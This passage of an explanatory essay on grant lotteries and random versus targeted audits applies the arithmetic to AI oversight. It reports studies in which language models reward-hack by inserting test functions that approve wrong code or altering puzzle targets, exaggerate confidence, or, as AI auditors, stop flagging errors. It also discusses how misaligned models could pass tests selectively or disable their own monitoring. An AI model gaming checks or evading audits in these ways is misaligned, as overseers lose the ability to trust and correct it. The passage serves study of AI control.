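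Wang describes a larger comparison that involved no lottery. Temporary stimulus money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had ranked below its usual cutoff, alongside 458 above it. The lower-ranked grants produced about as much citation impact per dollar. Groups of this size can detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so this is a much finer test than Volkswagen's, but the estimate is rough because citation counts are so uneven. The result suggests that proposals just below a cutoff are often about as good as those above it.

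Given these results, drawing lots among screened proposals seems unlikely to make research much worse, but a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected. Better evidence will take time, and the British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to judge grants that last up to two years.

### Acceptance and objections

Among Volkswagen grantees who answered a survey, 92% thought the draw promoted equal opportunity and 88% thought it reduced bias and conflicts of interest, but 56% worried that it could select weaker projects and 48% that it could harm winners' reputations. These respondents had all won grants. There may also have been only 25 of them, because every percentage is a multiple of four and 25 people replied in each of two survey rounds. In New Zealand, 63% of respondents accepted the draw for Explorer Grants and 40% wanted it in other schemes,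 but few people replied and winners were much more favorable than losers.

The Freiraum survey is more informative because applicants answered before they knew the result. They split almost evenly, with 49.6% preferring the early draw and 47.8% preferring conventional review, and reviewers were just as divided. Most applicants liked the smaller workload, but only 35% thought the draw was fairer and only 25% expected it to fund better proposals.

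The most common complaint about grant lotteries is that they are unfair to individual applicants. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram describe a small trial at the University of Leeds in which six applications entered a draw for one grant. One applicant objected that a proposal with a lower score could have won in place of theirs. The Leeds rules also allowed organizers to repeat the draw if chance favored a privileged group. They did not need to, but allowing a redraw weakens the commitment that Braverman and Garg's argument for lotteries depends on.

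Other critics think funders are giving up their main duty. At a Volkswagen conference in 2022, several researchers argued that funding decisions must always rest on scientific quality and that drawing lots risks being arbitrary. Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*, warns that science will suffer if funding agencies discourage expert judgment. Funders usually reply that experts still screen the proposals. The Swiss foundation avoids the word "lottery" because it suggests gambling, but it tells applicants when a draw decided their case. The Volkswagen and Austrian funders keep the use of a draw secret to protect winners from stigma.

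An early draw can also discard brilliant ideas before anyone reads them. In Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025), Luebber answered that there is hardly any data showing that other systems are better at finding such ideas. That is a fair point about the rarest successes, but Wang's results suggest that reviewers' average scores identify ordinary ones better than chance.

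### When AI lifts every proposal over the threshold

AI writing may be making it harder for reviewers to identify the weak proposals that a quality threshold is meant to exclude. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships set theirs at 70% of the maximum score. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that the share of proposals below it has fallen from about 20% to about 5%. They argue that AI has separated how a proposal reads from its scientific substance. The 2025 round attracted 17,066 applications for 1,610 fellowships, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026). Science|Business reports in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* that some proposals scoring 97 out of 100 were not funded.

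The timing only loosely fits the idea that AI raised the scores. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, describes scores as following a consistent trend from 2018 to 2024 and then jumping in 2025, with the least change in the social sciences. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so one might have expected a more gradual rise, unless AI tools only recently became good enough or common enough to matter. Applications also rose by 64% in 2025, which the European Commission attributes to researchers from outside the EU. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* points to Europe's recruitment campaign and to science cuts in the United States. An influx of strong candidates could have raised the scores even without AI.

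But newcomers cannot explain the whole change. If 20% of the 10,360 proposals in 2024 fell below the threshold, there were about 2,070 weak proposals that year, compared with only about 850 in 2025. Even if every additional proposal had been excellent, about 12% of the 2025 total should still have fallen below the threshold. Either the usual applicants wrote much better proposals or reviewers scored them more generously, and AI could have contributed to both. Reviewers could help settle this by scoring a mixture of old and new proposals without knowing their dates. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, whose study of 12 funders appears in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), say it is not yet possible to determine how much of such changes AI use explains.

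In a lottery, a threshold that almost every proposal passes barely improves the chances of those that pass. The Marie Curie program ranks proposals and does not draw lots, but its figures can be used to estimate this effect. A draw among all eligible proposals in 2025 would have given each a 9.6% chance. Excluding the bottom 5% would have raised this to only 10.1%, compared with 12% if the threshold had still excluded a fifth of them. The program could set a higher threshold, but when many scores are close together near the top, small differences in wording could decide which proposals enter the draw.

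In the running example, if AI writing got all 100 hopeless proposals into the pool, the threshold draw would become a uniform draw from all 200 proposals, and the acceptable honest ones would get an average of nine slots instead of 18.

Rees and Wilsdon think bans on AI writing are impossible to enforce, and suggest judging research teams more on their past work than on their written proposals. A laboratory could similarly consider how often a model's earlier proposals passed verification. But a new model would have no such record, and a good record on easy problems might not predict success on hard ones.

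### From human applicants to AI systems

The practical experience from grant lotteries transfers most easily to AI proposals. A draw costs almost nothing to run, and reviewers who doubted it have usually been willing to work with it. A laboratory could copy the Volkswagen design by filling some slots with judges' favorites and others by a draw. It would learn faster than a funder, because verification tests a proposal directly, while a grant may take years to show results. With ten slots of each kind per round, it would match the size of the Volkswagen comparison in about six rounds.

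Evidence about manipulation is much scarcer. Drawing lots has a long history as a defense against corruption. Bischler's talk mentioned that Athens used it to make bribing officials impossible and Venice used it to limit the influence of wealthy clans. Modern funders have mostly measured diversity, cost and acceptance. None of these evaluations included deliberately misleading applications to see how many would win. The Austrian finding comes closest, since a weaker link to past citations suggests that draws can reduce the advantage of a strong reputation, although a reputation is harder to manufacture than a convincing text.

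Human applicants also submit few proposals each. Even the short Freiraum outline took its main author about six hours on average, and the Volkswagen program did not let people resubmit rejected ideas. An AI system could write thousands of outlines in six hours. Adding 5,792 eligible machine-written outlines to the 2024 draw would have doubled the pool, and those outlines would have taken, on average, half of the 500 places.

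## Random audits and the incentive to be honest

When people use most AI outputs unchecked, a bad output does harm if nobody catches it. Suppose a company deploys 200 AI-written code changes and its engineers can examine only 20 closely. If they examine the changes that look suspicious, a bad change that looks clean can escape the audit. If they choose at random, every change has a 10% chance of being audited, however clean it looks.

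### Habits and single events

On average, the 20 audits reach only one of the ten bad changes, and the other nine stay in service unless the engineers look further. The audit is more useful as a warning, because one bad change suggests that there may be others like it. If *b* of *n* outputs are bad and people audit *m* at random, the chance of finding at least one bad output is

1 − C(n − b, m) / C(n, m),

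where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. The table applies this formula to 200 outputs, assuming that an audit always recognizes a bad one.

| Bad outputs among 200 | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 11 |

Random audits therefore reveal repeated behavior but usually miss single events. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about audits of private records. Rare faults become harder to find as the number of items grows. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter AI model whose file contains about 27 million blocks. A checker would have to recompute at least 95% of the blocks to have a 95% chance of finding a single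 altered one.

Repeated audits help if the fault persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls each year and recognizes a deficient one 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three. If the engineers also recognize 80% of the bad changes they inspect, their chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 66% to 57%. But if the same habit produces ten bad changes in each of three batches, they have a 92% chance of noticing it by the end. A bad change that happens only once can be sampled only once, so its chance of discovery stays at 8%.

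Random audits can miss habits that are common only in unusual circumstances. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models on the scores of flawed reward models. After training with one of these, the models invented details in 97% to 100% of test questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, up from 83% to 95% before this training. Anyone who checked one of these answers would probably have found the fault. But the ordinary prompts in the study rarely asked about such things, so a random sample of everyday answers could easily have missed it.

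### The inspection game

Audits can also discourage bad outputs in the first place. Game theorists study this in the *inspection game*, where an inspector with limited capacity decides what to inspect and another party decides whether to break the rules. Suppose a bad output gains a model *g* if nobody catches it and costs the model a penalty *L* if somebody does, while an honest output gains and costs nothing. Let *p* be the chance of an audit and *d* the chance that an audit recognizes a bad output. The average payoff from a bad output is then

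(1 − pd)·g − pd·L.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ g / (d(g + L)).

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, the audit rate has to be at least 1/(0.8 × 5), or 25%. The company in the example audits only 10% of its code changes, so it would need 50 audits instead of 20, or a penalty of 11.5 instead of 4.

This condition does not depend on the number of bad outputs, so a sufficient audit rate deters a single bad output as well as a habit, even though the audit would probably miss a single one. Deterrence is therefore a useful complement to detection, provided that the penalty affects the model's behavior.

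A random draw prevents persuasion from affecting *p*, but persuasion can still affect *d*. An output can be written so convincingly that the engineer who audits it finds nothing wrong. If this halves *d* to 0.4, the required audit rate doubles to 50%, and at *d* = 0.2 the company would have to audit everything. Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive, because they reduce the benefit of honesty. If one in ten audits of honest outputs wrongly leads to a penalty, the required rate in the original example rises from 25% to 28%.

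### What counts as a penalty

For an AI system, a penalty can mean a lower reward in training, withdrawal from use or closer review of its later work. A lower training reward makes the penalized behavior less likely in future outputs, even if the model does not anticipate an audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this limited sense.

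Wang and colleagues tested penalties of this kind. During training, the flawed reward model scored unaudited answers. Audited answers received a more accurate score, minus a fine if the flawed model's score had been too high by more than a set tolerance. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, which barely improved on no audits, although in a simple economic model the two deter equally well if the expected fine is the same. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 2%, with fines a tenth as large, raised the trained model's win rate with independent AI judges by about four percentage points.

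One likely reason is that the training compared eight answers to each prompt. At a 2% audit rate, only about 15% of these groups would contain any audited answer, compared with 83% at a 20% rate, so the model would rarely have a fine to learn from. The comparison also favored frequent audits because each audit replaced a flawed score with a more accurate one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better scores rather than from the fines, and it took ten times as many audits.

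Withdrawal works differently because its effect depends on what the model or its developer would lose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about checking the work of companies that run AI models for customers, argues that being caught even once would permanently destroy trust, and that this adds to the deterrent. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but a model that its developers are about to replace has much less to lose.

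Deterrence fails if one success is worth more than any penalty. With *L* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, even auditing every output does not deter a model once *g* exceeds 16, because the one-in-five chance of going undetected is then worth more to it than the four-in-five chance of a penalty takes away. A code change that let a misaligned model disable its own monitoring might be worth far more than that to the model, and might also prevent anyone from applying the penalty. Random audits are least likely to find single events of this kind, so these events need safeguards that do not depend on later detection or fear of punishment.

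Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider what developers can achieve if all they can do is refuse to deploy a model. They assume that a misaligned model gains only by misbehaving in real use, cannot tell real tasks from tests, and does not remember earlier tasks. If it always behaves well, it gets deployed but gains nothing, and if it misbehaves too often, it fails the tests.

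Suppose that a model gains 9 points by misbehaving in real use and loses 1 by behaving well there, and that developers deploy it only if it passes every test. With five tests, its best strategy is to behave well 75% of the time, which gives it about a 24% chance of passing them all. With 20 tests, its best strategy is to behave well 86% of the time, and its chance of passing them all falls to about 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can screen out nearly all misaligned models in this setting, even if the model gets partial clues about which tasks are real. The result would not help with a model that could always tell real tasks from tests.

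### Commitment and the paradox of penalties

The audit rate of 25% in the earlier example deters bad outputs only if the auditor keeps to it. Suppose each audit costs the auditor *c*, and catching a bad output is worth *B*. If a share *s* of outputs is bad, an audit is worth d·s·B on average, so an auditor who is free to choose will audit only when

s ≥ c / (dB).

If fewer outputs are bad, auditing no longer seems worthwhile and the auditor stops, which restores the incentive to produce bad outputs. The two sides are in balance when the share of bad outputs is *c*/(*dB*) and the audit rate is *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)). With *c* = 1, *B* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, 12.5% of outputs are bad.

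The penalty *L* does not appear in the formula for the share of bad outputs. Raising it from 4 to 9 lets the auditor halve the audit rate, from 25% to 12.5%, but the share of bad outputs stays at 12.5%. Game theorists call this the *paradox of penalties*. Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of AI oversight, and they cite laboratory experiments with people that partly support it. In those experiments, higher penalties led inspectors to inspect less, but people also broke the rules less often than the theory predicts.

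The paradox disappears when the auditor commits to audit rates in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies such an auditor facing agents who respond in the way that is worst for the auditor. In this model, a higher penalty never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can reduce the audit rate in proportion, which keeps the incentives unchanged and saves money.

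Their example shows how sharply behavior can change with the audit rate. Half of the applicants for a benefit are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming the larger amount pays 4. An applicant entitled to 1 therefore expects 2 − 4*p* from lying, which equals the honest payment of 1 when *p* is 25%. If everyone calculates perfectly, all of these applicants lie below that rate and none do above it. Crossing the threshold raises the agency's net benefit per applicant from about 0.25 to almost 1.9, so auditing slightly too little loses most of the benefit.

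Lying is harder to deter when the audit budget is limited. Suppose there are 200 applicants, and the agency audits only those who claim the larger benefit. If everyone is honest, 100 people claim it, and just over 25 audits are enough to deter lying. If everyone claims it, the agency needs more than 50. Das and colleagues prove that with 50 or fewer, universal lying can persist under any audit rule. A company that sets its audit budget while its models behave well may therefore be unable to restore good behavior with the same budget once misbehavior has spread. Even when audits cover all outputs equally, a fixed number of audits becomes less effective as output grows, since 20 audits cover 10% of 200 code changes but only 1% of 2,000.

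The auditor should announce the audit rate and keep the draw secret. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that when people cannot observe an audit policy, they respond to what they believe the rate is. If they underestimate it, the audits deter less than they could.

Chen and colleagues analyze developers who leave a model's memory intact but run a random number of tests, so that the model can never predict whether the next task is real. The tests work if the developers can commit to this method, and are useless otherwise. Commitment can also be uncomfortable, because the method sometimes requires developers to deploy a model that may be misaligned without having learned anything about it. They are then tempted to abandon the method, much as Braverman and Garg found that people running lotteries are tempted to overrule the draw.

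### When a trained auditor stops auditing

Agarwal and colleagues tested a solver and an auditor that learn together. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. The solver wrote code for a problem or declined to answer. The auditor then either stayed silent or wrote a single test that the code should fail if it was faulty. During training, a separate program chose among eight sets of rewards and penalties, favoring those that had recently produced better results.

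With these changing rewards, the share of problems for which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at around 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and when the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues report the difference between 60% and 29% as a 52% reduction. On a separate set of 400 problems, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with the simpler fixed set. The solver with changing rewards submitted less wrong code partly because it declined more often, and it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with simple fixed rewards. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

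The failure of the other fixed set is more relevant to commitment because it shows that an AI auditor can learn to stop auditing. Midway through training, its auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of the solver's code. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved, so checking no longer seemed worthwhile, as in the inspection game. But about 60% of that solver's submissions were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor had many errors to catch. The rewards may be a better explanation, since there was no penalty for staying silent about wrong code, while writing an invalid test carried the largest penalty in the set.

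Proposals for AI oversight often reserve part of the review budget for random checks of outputs that nobody has flagged. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues suggest, a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a fixed, random share of the others. The draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model learns about it in advance. An auditor that doesn't flag an error therefore risks having the judge find it. The training experiments did not include this random review.

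### When a model's own report decides what gets checked

Auditors often rely on a model's output to decide where to look. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker can test this report by changing one part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's score falls as the squared difference between the report and this measurement grows.

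If the checker chooses which parts to check based only on the influence the model reports, a model that reports zero influence for every part receives no checks and loses no points. An honest report loses some points when checked, because a few repetitions give only a rough measurement. Zhang and colleagues prove that giving every part some chance of a check, whatever the report says, can make honesty better than reporting zero influence. The checker can still spend the rest of the budget on the parts reported as important.

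Researchers tested five commercial language models. When the payoffs were spelled out, the models switched almost completely between honest reports and empty ones as the audit rule changed. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly found that language models systematically exaggerated their confidence when this could win them tasks, but did so much less once they had help calculating the payoffs of a scoring system backed by audits. Announcing an audit rate may therefore have little effect on a model that does not work out what the rate implies, a limitation that penalties during training do not have.

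### One claim or four

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested how much of a proposal an audit needs to cover. Two GPT-4.1 agents played a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed trades and made four checkable claims about each one, including its purpose and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals at random. Depending on the version of the experiment, it checked one randomly chosen claim, two, or all four. Each version ran for 1,000 proposals.

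| Claims checked per audit | Audits that found a fault | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

Checking one claim did about as well as checking all four. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to deterrence, because a trader who does not know which claim the risk manager will check has a reason to make all of them accurate.

Their own condition for deterrence makes it unlikely that the audits kept the trader honest. The condition matches the one for the inspection game, apart from small differences in the effort of writing the claims. In the standard version, the trader gained 1 from an approved bad trade and lost 2 if caught, so honesty was the better choice only if the chance of detection was at least a third. Only 30% of proposals were audited, so that chance could not exceed 30%. In another version, the gain was 2 and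 the penalty 1, which raised the required chance to 67%, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. Such trades also made up less than 1% of approvals in a version with no audits. The trader's honesty probably had another cause, such as GPT-4.1's training.

The zero in the table is also puzzling, because if a full check finds a fault in 26% of audits, a random check of one claim should find one in at least 6%. It might find none if the faults were contradictions between claims, which are only visible when claims are compared. In that case, single-claim checks would miss the most common fault in the experiment. The audits were also always accurate and the agents never met twice, so the result is weak evidence about a trader who learns to cheat over time.

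The claims made a much larger difference than the audits. For trades that were within the rules but close to the limits, the risk manager's approval rate rose from under 10% without claims to over 96% with them, even when it audited nothing.

### Spot checks inside one long output

The same arithmetic applies to random audits of the parts of a single output. If a report makes *c* claims and one is false, checking *k* of them at random finds the false one with probability k/c. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving that a language model's answer came from the promised computation. In one test, the method checked 3 of 161 randomly selectable parts, so it would have found a single bad part 1.9% of the time. Checking each part more rigorously would not help, because the audit would probably not select the bad part. An even chance of finding it would take 37 independent audits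 of the same computation.

Several checkers can share the work, but they should coordinate. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) simulated an output of 20 segments, two of them altered. Ten checkers who each picked one segment independently found an altered one about 65% of the time. Dividing the segments among themselves would have raised the chance to 76%, because no two checkers would have picked the same one. When each checked two segments without coordinating, the chance rose to 88%, but 20 coordinated checks would have covered the entire output.

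The strength of an audit also depends on who decides what counts as a claim. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an event organizer asks a language model whether a schedule meets a list of requirements, then checks some of them at random. The organizer writes the list before the conversation starts, so the model's answers cannot change what gets checked. If the model instead divided its own report into claims, it could add many that are true but trivial. When one claim in a report of 50 is false, five random checks find it 10% of the time. Adding 450 trivial claims lowers that to 1%.

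Some formats, such as *probabilistically checkable proofs*, encode an argument so that any supposed proof of a false statement contains errors in a substantial share of its positions. A checker can then catch a false proof by reading a few positions at random. If at least 10% of the positions must be wrong, 29 checks find an error with 95% probability, however long the proof is. Finding a single false claim among 1,000 with the same probability would take 950 checks.

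*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to computations that repeatedly consult an outside source, such as human judges. The computation must be *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a share ε of the source's answers is wrong. To defend a false result, a model must therefore misreport more than that share of the answers. If the checker compares about 1/ε randomly chosen answers with the source, it has a good chance of catching a misreported one. An encoding like that of a probabilistically checkable proof protects the rest of the computation. Before each question about the encoded record, the checker also returns the model to an earlier saved state, so that the model cannot adjust its answer to earlier questions.

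In an experiment, the outside source was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits. The largest computation consulted it about 67 million times. The checker typically consulted it only about 76 times, whatever the size of the computation. But the method also involves other work, so it saved time only for computations that consulted the program more than about seven million times. For the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long as repeating the work, not counting the one-time preparation.

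Few research proposals are robust in this sense. A conclusion that averages thousands of separate judgments might be, but one false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and one bad assumption can ruin an experiment. The encoding also requires a precisely specified computation, and an argument in ordinary prose is not one. For most reports and plans, a random check of a few claims will therefore find errors that occur often but probably miss a single decisive one.

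## Random checks compared with targeted checks

Governments have tested audits on a much larger scale than AI developers have. They raised the chance of an inspection for some villages, towns or factories and compared them with others. These experiments show that audits can deter misconduct, but they give less support to choosing the audits at random, because inspectors with good information achieve more by inspecting the places where they expect misconduct.

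### Raising the chance of an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. The government audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before building began that the agency would definitely audit their project and read out its findings at a public meeting.

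To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages so that the road's cost could be estimated. The gap between the estimated cost and the village's accounts averaged 27.7% in ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. Most of the villages expecting an audit had not yet been audited when the engineers came, and the few that had been audited had no smaller a gap, so the threat alone seems to have reduced theft.

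About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was guaranteed. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. In inspection-game terms, the chance of an audit was 100%, but the chance that it led to a penalty was low. Village heads who faced reelection within two years had more to lose, and only about 6% went missing in their villages.

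Some of the misconduct also shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. Officials who expected an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives. Even in ordinary villages, officials exaggerated the quantity of materials and labor but reported prices accurately, probably because prices are easier to verify. An AI system trained under predictable audits might similarly learn to put its faults where auditors seldom look.

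Olken's audits were certain to happen, so they do not show what a modest random risk would do. A Brazilian experiment comes closer. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2011) report that temporarily raising local governments' annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption by about 10 points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. But they found no evidence that the added risk improved health services or compliance with the eligibility rules for cash transfers. The same increase in audit risk can therefore reduce one kind of misconduct substantially without visibly affecting another.

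### Random checks on the auditors

Auditors can themselves report false results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions. Each factory chose its own auditor and often paid it less than the measurements would have cost. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of audits falsely put emissions below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result.

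Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on half of 473 factories. Each of these factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

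False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The factories then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so it cannot show how much the random rechecks contributed. Gujarat later adopted the main elements of the new system. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

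A laboratory that relies on AI reviewers could copy the rechecks by having independent experts repeat a random fifth of the reviews. This would take far fewer experts than reviewing every proposal, and would show whether the AI reviewers had started to approve whatever the proposal writers produced.

### When inspectors choose where to go

The Gujarat regulator also had its own inspectors. A second experiment roughly doubled their visits to randomly chosen factories, but pollution fell only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, written by the researchers, explains that the extra visits found more factories just above the legal limit but did not find more at five or ten times the limit. Inspectors already knew about most of the worst polluters and visited them often. The regulator punished only extreme violations, so a typical factory faced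 little risk of punishment however often it was inspected.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) used the experiment to model how factories respond to inspections. From a simulation, they estimated that the visits inspectors chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The estimated advantage depends partly on the regulator's habit of punishing only the worst cases. Targeted visits did better even though the regulator's information was poor, consisting largely of a few half-hour spot checks a year.

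Workplace safety inspections in the United States provide similar evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly allocated some inspections in a program for workplaces with high injury rates, two to four times the national average according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries.

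Random inspections made that estimate possible. If OSHA had always visited the most dangerous workplaces, researchers would have struggled to tell whether inspections prevented injuries or unusually bad years were simply followed by more ordinary ones. Random selection let them compare inspected workplaces fairly with uninspected ones, and they could use the results to work out where to send inspectors next.

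In both programs, inspectors used signs that are fairly hard to fake, such as a factory's past pollution or the number of people hurt. Employers can underreport injuries, but hiding a serious one takes effort and risks exposure. The private audits in Gujarat were much less reliable. A regulator that inspected only the factories with reported emissions above the limit would have missed every false report of compliance.

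### Audits during AI training

The closest AI evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained small language models on two tasks where a quick test set the reward and a more thorough check could show whether the model had solved the problem. In the first task, Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to programming problems. The quick test would run a testing function if the model included one in its answer, so the model could pass by writing a function that approved a wrong solution. In the second, Qwen2.5-3B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the target in its solution file. The thorough check used the programming problem's real tests or the puzzle's original numbers and target.

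The model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem and eight to each number puzzle. Training then compared every answer with the others in its group and made those with above-average rewards more likely. An undetected cheat therefore gains most when few other answers to the same problem pass. If *k* of *K* answers pass and the rest all receive the same lower reward, the push toward each passing answer is

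√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k)).

With 16 answers, this is 3.75 if only one passes, 0.97 if eight do and zero if all do.

Li and colleagues used this pattern to choose their audits. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passing answers, they audited every passing answer in each group until they had used their budget, which covered a third of all passing answers in the programming task and 28% in the number task. If an audit caught an answer cheating, its reward was set below the reward for failing by the same amount that the reward for passing exceeded it. In the programming task, passing earned 3.5, failing earned 0.5 and getting caught earned −2.5.

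Each run lasted 40 training steps and started with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its answers. The table shows the share of answers in which the model cheated during the last ten steps. Every rule with audits used the same penalty, and the three rules that audited only some answers could audit the same percentage of them.

| Answers audited | Programming task | Number task |
|---|---|---|
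| None | 53% | – |
| Random individual answers | 46–56% | – |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 50% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0–0.2% | 0.1% |
| All passing answers | 0% | 0.1% |

The ranges come from three runs, and the number-task figures come from one run of each rule. In the programming task, targeting also used about half as many audits as random selection, because the audit budget was a fraction of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once the model stopped cheating. On new programming problems, models trained with random group audits cheated 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for those trained with targeted audits.

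These figures understate how differently the models behaved. At the end of training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers still supplied their own testing function, including nearly all the correct ones. With targeted audits, fewer than 0.4% did.

### Why random audits failed with the same penalty

The targeted audits found somewhat more cheats than the audits of random groups. In the first five training steps, 55% to 63% of targeted audits caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of random ones. More importantly, targeting removed the cheats that training would otherwise have reinforced most strongly.

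The deterrence condition from the inspection game also helps explain the result. In the programming task, an undetected cheat earned 3 more than a failed answer, and a detected cheat earned 3 less. The random audit rate therefore had to exceed 50% for cheating to earn less on average than failing, but the actual rate was a third. This calculation leaves out how the training method rescales rewards within each group, but it suggests that random audits might work with a larger penalty.

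In the number task, Li and colleagues audited individual answers at random and lowered the reward for a detected cheat from −0.8 to −5.94, so that the average reward for cheating was the same as under a full audit. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs, but the models' accuracy on new puzzles was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits. Auditing random groups and enlarging the corrections also reduced cheating, to between 0.4% and 2.2%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

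A full audit came within about two points of the targeted rule, so Li and colleagues attribute the loss to noise from the random audits and to how the audits were spread across groups. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that frequent small penalties train a model better than rare large ones. In the programming task, the enlarged group corrections did about as well as targeting. However, accuracy on that task hardly changed even when cheating was widespread, so a loss would have been hard to see.

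Raising the penalty has limits too. The programming task's training method rescaled the rewards in each group, which capped the effect of any single penalty. With a reward of −11.5 for detected cheats and 40% of passing answers audited, random group audits still failed to stop the cheating in both runs. Random audits of individual answers stopped it in one run, but in the other the cheating rate rose to 13.7% by the end.

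Targeting also needed a sufficient budget and penalty. When Li and colleagues audited only 10% of passing answers in the programming task, the final cheating rates in two runs were 40% and 45%. When they audited 20%, cheating almost disappeared. When detected cheats received only the reward for failing, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%, slightly higher than auditing eight random groups did. With the larger penalty, the same targeted audits reduced cheating to 0.04%.

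Developers may be able to judge a budget before committing to it. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 problems at the start of a run and calculated whether training would, on balance, push the model toward or away from its cheats. In 33 of 39 runs, the direction correctly predicted whether cheating would persist. But a larger push away from cheating did not reliably lead to a better result, and the calculation requires thorough checks on the sample.

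The experiments covered only two tasks, small models and short training runs. The thorough check was also reliable and required fairly few resources, unlike an expert's examination of a research plan. Li and colleagues warn that if a thorough check had blind spots, the same method would push the model toward them.

### When the warning sign disappears

Targeting works only while the warning sign separates bad outputs from good ones. In the programming runs with the weaker penalty, cheating spread to problems where most answers passed. Groups with at least 12 passing answers out of 16 at first contained about half of the cheats, and later over 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more cheats than random groups did. In another test, Li and colleagues started with a model that had trained longer without audits. A 20% audit budget had worked with the earlier model, but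 with this one, 31% of answers were still cheats.

The models had not planned to evade the audits. If a model cheats on every answer to a hard problem, all the answers pass and the problem looks easy. Successful cheating can therefore remove its own warning sign once it becomes a habit, which is a reason to start auditing early.

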